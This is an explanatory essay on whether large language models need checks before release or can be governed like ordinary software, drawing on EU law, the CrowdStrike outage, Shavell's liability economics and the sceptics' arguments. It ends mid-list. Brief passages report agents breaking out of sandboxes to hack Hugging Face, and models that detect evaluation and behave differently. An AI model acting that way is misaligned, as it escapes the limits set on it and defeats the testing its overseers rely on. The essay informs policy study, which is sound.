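# Whether the harms of large language models justify checks before release, or resemble ordinary software risks

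## Language models, ordinary software and checks before release

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the United States and most other countries, a company may release a new model to the public without permission, as it may a web browser or a game. Some researchers and policymakers think this should continue because a language model only produces text, adds little danger to what people can already find or do, and can be corrected after release like other software. Others think some harms are too large or too hard to reverse to wait for, so models should be tested, and perhaps approved, before release.

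Much of this debate concerns which older technology language models resemble. It therefore helps to know how they differ from other programs, and how well the usual way of governing software has worked.

### How language models work

Training has two stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The training program then checks which word came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that word more probable. It repeats this across a large part of the written internet. The parameters, or weights, are numbers, and a large model has many billions of them. In the second stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises. This turns the text predictor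 into a model that answers questions, and developers also use this stage to make it decline certain requests.

Developers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line. A programmer who finds a bug in a spreadsheet can usually find the faulty line and change it, but the developer of a model that gives dangerous advice has no such line to fix. The developer relies instead on safeguards: further training, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Because a model's behaviour is not written out in code, developers also learn what a new model can do largely by trying it. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because nobody has yet tried anything quite like them.

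A chatbot shows a language model's text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that its output causes actions. The model can be the same in both. In an agent, a program reads the model's output, carries out any command it contains (such as deleting a file or submitting a form), and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command. This loop can run for hours without a person reading each step.

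A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. Anyone can download an open-weight model's numerical parameters and run the model on their own hardware. Nobody can recall those copies, and releasing a safer version later doesn't change them.

### How ordinary software is governed

A company that finishes a payroll program can start selling it the same day. The licence that customers click through typically supplies the program "as is" and disclaims liability for losses as far as the law allows. Researchers who find a security hole customarily tell the maker privately and give it time to write a patch. The hole then gets a number in a public list, the best known being the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that users know what to update. The system relies almost entirely on liability, recalls, fines and software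 fixes, which apply once harm has occurred or someone has found a flaw.

It is questionable how well this works even for ordinary programs. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) describes widespread vulnerabilities and insufficient, inconsistent security updates, and notes that no existing EU law directly set mandatory security requirements for digital products in general. Liability was also uncertain, because lawyers in Europe used to dispute whether software counted as a "product" under product liability law, as heise online reported in *Software providers beware*.

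The largest recent software failure came from CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to that software crashed millions of Windows machines within 90 minutes and disrupted hospitals, banks and airports, according to the news site Semafor. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but a disproportionate share belonged to large organisations that run essential services.

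Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the loss to the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft, and the worldwide loss at perhaps $15 billion. These are one firm's early estimates and indicate only the order of magnitude. Gorelick (2024) reported estimates that insurance would not cover the vast majority of the damage.

Repair was fairly quick. By CrowdStrike's count, reported in ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*, more than 97% of the Windows machines running its program were back online by 24 July. Some of the work was manual because machines that crashed on startup could not simply download the corrected file, and Microsoft published instructions and scripts to help. CrowdStrike responded to this failure of ordinary software by promising more internal testing before release and staggered releases of future updates.

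### Software that regulators vet first

Some software already needs approval before release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices that carry more than minimal risk, and a program that reads X-rays counts as a device. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) lists three routes to authorisation. A maker can show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (510(k)), ask the FDA to classify a new kind of device of low or moderate risk (De Novo), or apply for full premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,250 devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology. Most were narrow systems, and none used generative AI, the category that includes language models.

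The FDA continues to supervise devices after they are sold. It keeps a database of adverse events, can order changes to labels, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. It can also approve a maker's planned changes to a device in advance, so that each update does not have to go through the process again.

Aviation follows a similar pattern. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design together with all its component parts, then separately certifies the manufacture of copies. Flight software is certified as part of the aircraft. The 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon led to the agency's creation.

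In both fields, whether a product must be vetted depends on the use for which its maker sells it and what happens to people if it fails in that use, and has little to do with how sophisticated the code is. This criterion fits a general-purpose language model badly, because its developer sells it for nearly everything. A company needs the FDA's permission to market a program for diagnosing skin cancer, but ordinarily doesn't need it to offer a general chatbot, even if the chatbot answers a question about a mole. A rule meant for language models as such would need another criterion, such as the model's measured abilities or the amount of computing power used to train it.

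### What two European laws change

The European Union has moved closer to regulating software like other products. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers the security of software and hardware that connect to a device or network. It exempts medical devices, vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own laws.

The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within one month for a severe incident, according to *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities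 in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. From then on, under Article 6 in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer may sell a product only if the product meets the security requirements and the manufacturer has a proper process for handling vulnerabilities. For the vast majority of products, though, the manufacturer certifies its own compliance without an outside body, as the law firm CMS explains. Products that protect other products face stricter assessment, and the Act lists "end-point security", CrowdStrike's business, among them. It is doubtful that such an assessment would have stopped one bad update, since it covers a product and a company's processes, not every file the company later sends out.

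The Act probably covers more language model products than one might expect but does not address most of the dispute about them. It appears to cover an app that relies on a model on the developer's servers, because it includes remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions. But the Act addresses weaknesses in the product that attackers can exploit, and a chatbot that gives a stranger accurate instructions for attacking someone else may have no such weakness.

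The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), strengthens remedies after a product is sold but adds no checks before sale. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. A manufacturer that can still update its software is liable for defective updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A contract cannot exclude this liability to the injured person, so an "as is" clause does not block such claims.

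The Directive still has considerable limits. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Companies cannot claim for lost revenue, which excludes nearly all the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The Directive does not count "information" as a product, so a court might regard a chatbot's harmful answer as information and therefore not covered, even though the model itself is a product.

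The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Fewer than four months before that deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve others had drafts. Both the Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act exclude free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, so they may not cover some open-weight models.

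### From disclosure to approval

A pre-release check is any test or review of a model before its developer offers it to the public, whether voluntary or required by law. Legal requirements could range from mild to severe. Suppose a developer has a new model that can break into well-defended computer networks.

Under a *disclosure* rule, the developer must publish what it knows, such as its safety policy and test results. If it never tested for hacking, it has nothing to publish about it. A *duty to test* requires the developer to look for particular dangers, but the developer still judges the results itself. In an *outside audit*, an independent body examines or repeats the tests, which makes a bad result harder to overlook or explain away. Under *notice to government*, a public authority receives the results, or access to the model itself, some time before release. The authority could then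 warn the people who defend networks or try to persuade the developer to wait, but the notice rule alone does not let it forbid the release.

Under an *approval regime*, the developer may not release the model until a public authority permits it. In Mark and Scher's description, the company must first demonstrate safety through testing, analysis and threat modelling. The requirement could apply to training a model, publishing its weights, or offering access through the developer's servers. Approval is much stricter than the milder rules, mainly because they allow release when nobody can tell whether the model is safe. Mark and Scher regard approval as sound policy, but they warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for a technology that changes this fast. Actual laws, such as the EU's AI Act, tend to combine several of these kinds of requirement.

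### Measuring the harm and the value of a check

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, such as a search engine. It is a better guide to how strict a rule should be than danger in the abstract, because people could do a great deal of harm before language models existed. Uplift is the measured improvement in people's ability to do a task when given a model, compared with a control group. If 40 of 100 people complete a task with a search engine alone, and 55 of 100 similar people complete it with both a search engine and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

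Uplift is evidence about marginal risk, but the size of the uplift doesn't always match the size of the added risk. A model may help a lot with one step of a plan that fails at a later step anyway. Slight help may also add significant risk if very many people attempt the task. Once a capable open-weight model is in circulation, it becomes part of the baseline, so the next model of equal ability adds little.

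Three questions then apply to each case. The first is how realistic the harm is. It may have already happened, an experiment may have shown that it could happen, or the prediction of harm may rest on a chain of assumptions. In the CrowdStrike case, the harm did happen.

A trial installation on ordinary Windows machines would very likely have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's update before release, because it appeared immediately. Language models are harder to test because their inputs are unlimited, some harms emerge only over months of use, and, as Rost points out, recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

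The last question is whether the harm could be undone. This depends on two separate things: whether the developer can withdraw or repair the model, and whether the victims can recover what they lost. The first depends largely on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The CrowdStrike outage illustrates the second, because customers had nearly all their machines running again within a week, but most still had to bear the cost of the disruption.

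## The argument that text models carry little direct danger

The case against checks before release combines six premises:

1. A language model only outputs text, and a person has to act on it.
2. The information in that text is already available.
3. Models trained on text understand the world poorly.
4. Harm depends on how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses and not models.
5. Developers and governments can fix flaws after release.
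6. Vetting would entrench large firms and slow beneficial use.

The best-known defenders of the argument each hold parts of it. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made several of its points in April 2023, in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. They were responding to an open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That July, Howard replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest statement of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal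 but spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

The claims about text and about poor understanding described the chatbots of 2023 and are now the most outdated. The other four are still partly valid, mostly as reasons to prefer some kinds of checks to others.

### "It only outputs text"

Howard gives the most exact version of the argument. A model is a mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another, and it can do nothing until someone connects it to a system that acts. Howard concludes that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity. With a chatbot, the person reading the output is the one who acts. If that person follows the model's instructions for committing fraud, they commit the fraud, and the law already deals with fraudsters.

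A model's text does no harm until somebody uses it, but a computer virus on a disk is also only a string of numbers until a machine runs it. The need for somebody to use a thing before it does harm therefore tells us little about how dangerous it is to hand out. The danger depends on how much must still happen between the output and the harm. In 2023, this usually involved a person, who could doubt the text and had to do the remaining work, though that person could also be the victim, as with some chatbot users in distress.

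An agent removes most of this barrier, because often nobody reads its commands before they take effect. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He thought the agents had followed their instructions, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep a program away from outside systems.

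He may well be right about the cause, but this is a different defence from "it only outputs text". Blaming whoever built the enclosure means accepting that a model's output can break into another company's systems. If bad enclosures are the problem, someone ought to inspect them before the agent runs.

Howard's argument is stronger because he allowed for this case. He wanted companies to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and he wanted safety checks and audits in advance for some connections. These checks would apply to the connection, not the model. But agents now get very general connections. An agent with a browser or a command line can reach many systems, even if no one decided to connect it to a power station. Howard's claim about development also fails once a developer runs a model as an agent during testing.

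### "The information is already available"

Information about bioweapons is easy to find online, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it makes no more sense to call bioterrorism an AI risk than an internet risk. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that models may lower some information barriers, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, meaning skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. They also recall an earlier scare, after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

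However, "available" information can be easy or hard to find and use. A procedure may be in a library where a novice would never find it, or would find it and not know why the third step keeps failing. A model that answers follow-up questions offers help that a search engine does not. How much it helps is an empirical question, and a large uplift among novices who already had a search engine would refute the premise for that task.

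The premise also doesn't cover information that did not exist until a model produced it, such as details of a software flaw that no website lists because nobody had found it. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a June 2026 letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, Ng described Anthropic's Mythos model as a significant step forward in automatically finding vulnerabilities in code.

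Kapoor and Narayanan reply that fuzzers, which are programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have outperformed people at finding vulnerabilities for years. Anyone can download them, and they became core tools for defence. This is a good reply, but it replaces the question of whether the information is available with the better question of what people can already do with the tools they have.

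### Marginal risk, step by step

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing how much risk a model adds. They designed it for open-weight models, but it works for others too. An analyst first describes who would attack whom, and how, then assesses the harm attackers do without the model and the existing defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to this harm and asks how easily defenders could adapt to the addition. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

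One threat is the scam email, in which a criminal sends an employee a personalised message to steal a password. This risk was already considerable, because people wrote convincing scams long before 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor list the existing defences: email filters, browser protection against malicious sites, security features in operating systems, and staff training. These developed over decades against human scammers, and most work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

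The evidence of added risk is easy to misread because experiments can miss harm that comes from volume. In an invented example, a scammer writes 10 personalised emails an hour and one recipient in 100 falls for them, which makes 0.1 victims an hour. With a model, the same scammer sends 1,000 equally convincing emails an hour and gets 10 victims. Harm has risen a hundredfold, yet an experiment that compared the persuasiveness of single emails would find no difference.

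Now suppose defenders improve their filters to stop 99 of every 100 emails that used to get through. The scammer is back to 0.1 victims an hour. The conclusion depends heavily on whether filters can improve that much and on how many potential victims have good filters.

A check on the model would do little here. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that information is in the attacker's own code. No test before release could separate the two uses, and a model that refused to write persuasive emails would be useless to many honest people. The sceptics are right about this threat, even if the added risk is large.

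The framework has two weak points. If analysts compare each new model only with the one before it, they may miss that small increases in risk over ten releases add up to a large one. The framework also doesn't specify what to do when nobody has good evidence at the fourth step, which is usually the case with a new frontier model. The decision to release the model or wait then depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions or on the developer.

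### "Models trained on text understand the world poorly"

In 2023 LeCun argued that people mistake fluency for intelligence. He said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars still needed human help, and that language models had trained on around a trillion words, which would take a person some 22,000 years to read. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models have these only in a very primitive form or not at all.

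He supported this with two calculations, the first comparing a child's visual input with a model's training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes through sight alone, about fifty times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text in a large training set. The blogger who compiled the highlights noted that another estimate of the nerve's capacity is ten times lower, which would cut the ratio to about five.

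The second concerns errors. Suppose each token independently has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the range of reasonable answers. An answer of *n* tokens then has a probability of (1 − *e*)^*n* of staying within that range. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays within the range 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does.

LeCun called the independence of errors a very strong assumption, and it doesn't hold for agents. An agent that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again can recover from its mistakes. The Batch describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max spent 35 hours speeding up a piece of code for a type of hardware absent from its training. It called outside tools 1,158 times and tested candidate code 432 times. The final version was roughly ten times faster than the standard one, although by LeCun's formula the run should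 have gone wrong in the first few minutes.

Even if he is right about the physical world, we can conclude little from that about how dangerous text models are. Software is text, so a model that could never fill a dishwasher may still be able to break into a hospital's network. A model with a poor understanding of the world may even be more likely to cause accidents once it has tools. Where harm requires physical skill, as in laboratory work, that poor understanding may still limit the danger somewhat.

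LeCun mainly used this argument to claim that rules for human-level AI were premature, like designing seat belts before anyone has built a car. That could be true without having any bearing on whether to test models that already exist.

### "Regulate uses, not models"

As Howard says, most law holds people liable for the harm they do with a general-purpose tool, and generally does not hold the toolmaker liable. The maker of a computer or a pen does not have to guarantee that it can only be used for good. Narayanan and Kapoor add that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks, so the main defences must be placed where attacks happen. For biological weapons, that means screening orders and controlling who can obtain materials.

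Many people still hold this view. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the analyst Ben Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing laws sector by sector. A commentator in *Fortune* (2026) objected that testing before release covers how developers build systems and how those systems score, but not what they do once people use them.

In 2023 LeCun opposed rules on research and development but was "all for" regulating products. He thought government should step in when a product endangers public safety, as it does with drugs, airplanes and cars. He also said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. American carmakers certify their own cars, but drugs and aircraft need approval before sale. LeCun's stated position therefore leaves room for requiring approval of chatbots before release, and rules out only controls on training and research.

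Regulating uses works well if the law can reach the user and the defences downstream are adequate. Regulators can identify a hospital that buys a diagnostic program and threaten its licence, but they have no such hold over an anonymous criminal abroad, so stopping him depends entirely on the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would change their minds on cyberattacks if the balance between offence and defence shifted in favour of attackers. In the 2026 follow-up they accept that AI might upset this balance for a time, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

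The argument from context is convincing for persuasive emails but much less so for requests that are dangerous on almost any reading. The developer of a closed model can also look at an account's requests over weeks, which provide more context than the model has in one conversation.

### "Flaws can be fixed after release"

LeCun argued from the history of cars, which at first had poor brakes and no seat belts and ran on roads without traffic signals. Safety improved gradually. He said real harm is very difficult to identify before it occurs, so people correct it when it appears on a small scale. Ng added that governments can make companies shut down their servers but cannot switch off a pathogen after its release. For that reason, he thought the 1975 Asilomar conference had been right to set containment rules for some DNA experiments.

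Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests before release often miss the faults that matter. A program that the company Epic made to predict sepsis looked accurate in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had apparently not expected any. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

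These examples support the premise less than they appear to. The Bing and Gemini failures got through because nobody tested for them, and an outside tester would probably have found both within a day. Epic is a better example because a real validation took place and missed the problem. Even so, a trial in a few hospitals before general sale would have exposed it.

Fixing problems after release works when harm appears early and on a small scale, people can trace it to the product, and someone can withdraw the product. Self-driving cars nearly meet these conditions. Cruise deployed more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat social media as the opposite case, because researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds cause and regulators have been slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

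Ng's point about servers holds only for closed models. In the same conversation, he praised Meta for releasing LLaMA, an open-weight model. Under the standard he applied to pathogens, a dangerous open-weight model would call for precautions before release. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on release delay access by only a few months. This is a strong objection to relying on restrictions permanently, but a weaker one to a short delay if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

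### "Vetting entrenches large firms"

Howard argues that under a licensing regime, a new company would need permission to build a model as good as those the incumbents already have, and a licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world. Staff at the licensed companies would keep full access to their models, while everyone else would get a restricted service. Rivals would have a strong incentive to steal a model, or to spend the roughly $100 million that GPT-4 may have cost to build one. Enforcement would be intrusive, because people can train models by pooling ordinary computers.

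LeCun made a similar charge in 2023, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported. He argued that early rules would strengthen big technology companies and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage. Concentration may also weaken security. Thousands of applications running on one model would share its vulnerabilities, much as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. A 2026 open letter defending open-weight models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, also warned of single points of failure.

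Ng's example of excessive regulation is hair braiding, for which many American states require hundreds of hours of training. He would prefer no regulation of braiding to these requirements.

These arguments concern the burden of checks and don't show that models carry little danger, so a person could accept them all and still want to vet a sufficiently dangerous model. The burden also varies a great deal with the kind of check. Howard's objections mostly concern licences to develop a model, whereas an audit that applied only to the few largest developers would hardly burden a new entrant.

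China provides some evidence against the premise, since review before release has evidently not reduced its market to a handful of firms. Public-facing AI services there must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before deployment, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare. The figure excludes developers who gave up, though, and a review concerned with political content may burden developers more or less than one concerned with weapons.

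The suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis, since the incumbents do support testing. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published plans that include it. Either self-interest or sincere worry could explain their support. According to Boys Club's *Are you there God*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and wants safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. Whether that would hurt small developers depends mainly on where the law sets the threshold for "capable".

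### What the sceptics accept in 2026

LeCun has changed his position least, while Ng has changed his more because of Mythos. Ng had long complained that lobbyists used science-fiction stories about human extinction to win burdensome rules. In his June 2026 letter, he wrote that this time "there is actually a legitimate risk". He expects defenders to benefit in the long run, because they can patch bugs that are easier to find. Until then, attackers may find flaws that defenders lacked the resources to look for, and he wants that period to be as short as possible. He therefore called a new White House order a reasonable compromise. Under the order, developers voluntarily share frontier models with the government. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute also gave the order credit for rejecting licensing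 and preclearance.

Later that month, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng wrote that Anthropic's limits on using its Claude Fable 5 model for hacking and bioweapons seemed well justified. He objected to the company's limits on using it to build competing models, and he opposed the government's export controls on it.

Kapoor and Narayanan judge a government measure by whether it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. They think voluntary evaluation before release needs relatively little justification and, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. In their view, licences and bans on open-weight models need much more justification.

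They would rather governments invest in resilience by helping schools, hospitals and utilities find their own vulnerabilities, paying people who report flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, which is an advantage over any check on models. But they acknowledge that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. Until someone pays for these defences, a delay before release may be one of the few protections a small hospital gets.

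## When a check before release beats paying for harm afterwards

If attackers use a language model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital may be able to sue the developer. A developer that expects to pay for such losses has a reason to look for dangers before release, even if no law requires a test. Supporters of mandatory checks therefore have to show that a model could do harm, and that either the prospect of paying later leaves developers too careless or payment comes too late to help.

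A classic comparison of the two approaches comes from an economist at Harvard Law School. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between liability for harm and regulation in advance:

- who knows more about the risk, the private party or the regulator
- whether the party that causes harm can pay for it
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit
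- what each system costs to administer

He thought that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

### Shavell's factors applied to a model developer

Shavell had put much of the argument into mathematical form a year earlier, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on care, and more care lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

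*x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*.

A company that faces liability but no regulation minimises something else:

*x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the probability that victims sue, *y* is the value of the company's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm *h* and those assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are equal, and the company takes the right amount of care without a regulator. If either condition fails, it takes too little care.

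Suppose a developer worth $50 billion might cause $1 trillion of harm. It can lose only what it has, so it bears at most 5% of the harm. Suppose also that $2 billion of precautions would cut the chance of this disaster by one percentage point. The precautions would save society an expected $10 billion but save the company only $500 million, so a company that considered only its own money would not take them. Higher damages would not help, because the company already stands to lose everything. The gap is smaller for a developer that belongs to a very large company, as Google DeepMind does, and the people who run these companies presumably care about more than money.

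Victims may also never sue, because the harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. Both are likely with language models. A business that loses money to a scam email seldom learns whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell explains how courts could correct for this by raising damages to *h*/*q*, the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it. If only one harm in ten leads to a payment, the injurer pays ten times the harm. But such awards soon exceed what a company owns, so this remedy works much better for small harms than for large ones.

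Liability usually has the advantage when companies know more about their own products than a regulator does. A regulator who cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, so low-risk companies spend too much on care and high-risk ones too little. A developer knows more than any official about how it trained its model, but it may not know what the model can do, and a government may know more about some dangers. For example, a weapons scientist with access to secret files can judge an answer about nerve agents that a programmer can't. Shavell extended his model to cases in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. Regulation can then correct for companies that underestimate the risk, whereas liability gives a company little reason to guard against a danger it doesn't suspect.

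Administrative cost is less clear-cut. Lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to examine safe products too. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Checks on frontier models would also be few. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected only a few companies to train such models, once or twice a year. Developers now release new versions more often than that, but there are still far fewer of them than ordinary programs.

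Liability is therefore weakest for harms that are very large or hard to trace. Even so, Shavell found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. If victims hardly ever sue, or the harm far exceeds the company's assets, liability no longer has this effect and safety depends on the standard alone. A developer worth $50 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm is probably in that position.

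### When a check is worth its cost

Even where liability is too weak, a particular test may not be worth running, because it can miss the danger or raise a false alarm. A simple rule takes both into account. Society gains from a check before release if

*p*·*d*·*L* > *k* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*D*

where

- *p* is the chance that the model has a serious flaw (a fixed number here, not Shavell's function)
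- *d* is the chance that the check finds the flaw
- *L* is the harm that only early action avoids
- *k* is the cost of testing and delay
- *f* is the false alarm rate, the chance that the check condemns a sound model
- *D* is the cost of holding back a sound model.

The left side is the harm the check is expected to prevent, and the right side is the check's expected cost. *L* excludes harm the developer could still prevent by fixing the model after release. So *L* is small when users notice a flaw quickly and the developer can patch it, and close to the whole harm when nobody can reverse the damage.

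The numbers in the table are invented. Testing and delay cost $50 million in every case. In the two irreversible cases, the check also rejects 5% of sound models, and holding one back costs $1 billion. This adds 0.99 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $49.5 million, to the expected cost.

| Invented case | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly fixed flaw | 0.1 | 0.5 | $20 million | $1 million | at least $50 million |
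| Irreversible harm, good test | 0.01 | 0.5 | $100 billion | $500 million | $99.5 million |
| Irreversible harm, weak test | 0.01 | 0.05 | $100 billion | $50 million | $99.5 million |

Checking for the quickly fixed flaw costs more than it saves, even though that flaw is ten times as likely as the irreversible one. A good test for the irreversible flaw prevents harm worth about five times what the test costs. A weak test for the same flaw finds only one in twenty and costs twice what it saves. Testing breaks even when it detects about one flaw in ten, so the case for a check before release depends largely on how well real tests detect danger.

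The answer also depends heavily on the other guesses. If holding back a sound model costs $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the expected cost rises to $545 million, and even the good test is no longer worth running. With the original costs, the good test is worth running as long as the chance of a flaw is above roughly 0.2%. Experts can easily disagree about whether the chance of something that has never happened is above or below 0.2%.

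The argument for requiring a test by law is that a company left to itself may skip one that would benefit society. If a developer is worth $50 billion and has a one-in-five chance of having to pay for irreversible harm, the good test for that harm saves it an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $50 billion, or $50 million. If the company bears the full $99.5 million cost of the test, it will not run it, although society would gain about $400 million.

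If the developer already tests its models, *d* should count only the flaws that the developer's tests would have missed. A test prevents harm only if someone acts on the result. Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, so people who particularly want to avoid catastrophes would accept more expensive checks than the rule justifies.

### Proposals for licences and approval

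*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper to which Howard replied that year, made a similar case for language models. Its writers included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the main existing paper proposing such regulation.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. The first reason weakens the usual argument that the company knows best. The other two increase *L*, because they limit what anyone can do after release.

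Their proposals were more modest than critics sometimes suggest. They wanted agreed safety standards, reports to regulators, risk assessments, and outside experts to examine models. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers too much.

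A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. The white paper also considered licences to develop models, since even before release, thieves can steal a model and a company can use it internally. Governments already regulate some products at this stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people in the United States who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

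Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out an approval scheme in much more detail, mainly by adapting the certification of aircraft designs. It would apply to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, forecasts its abilities and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then permits training.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
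3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
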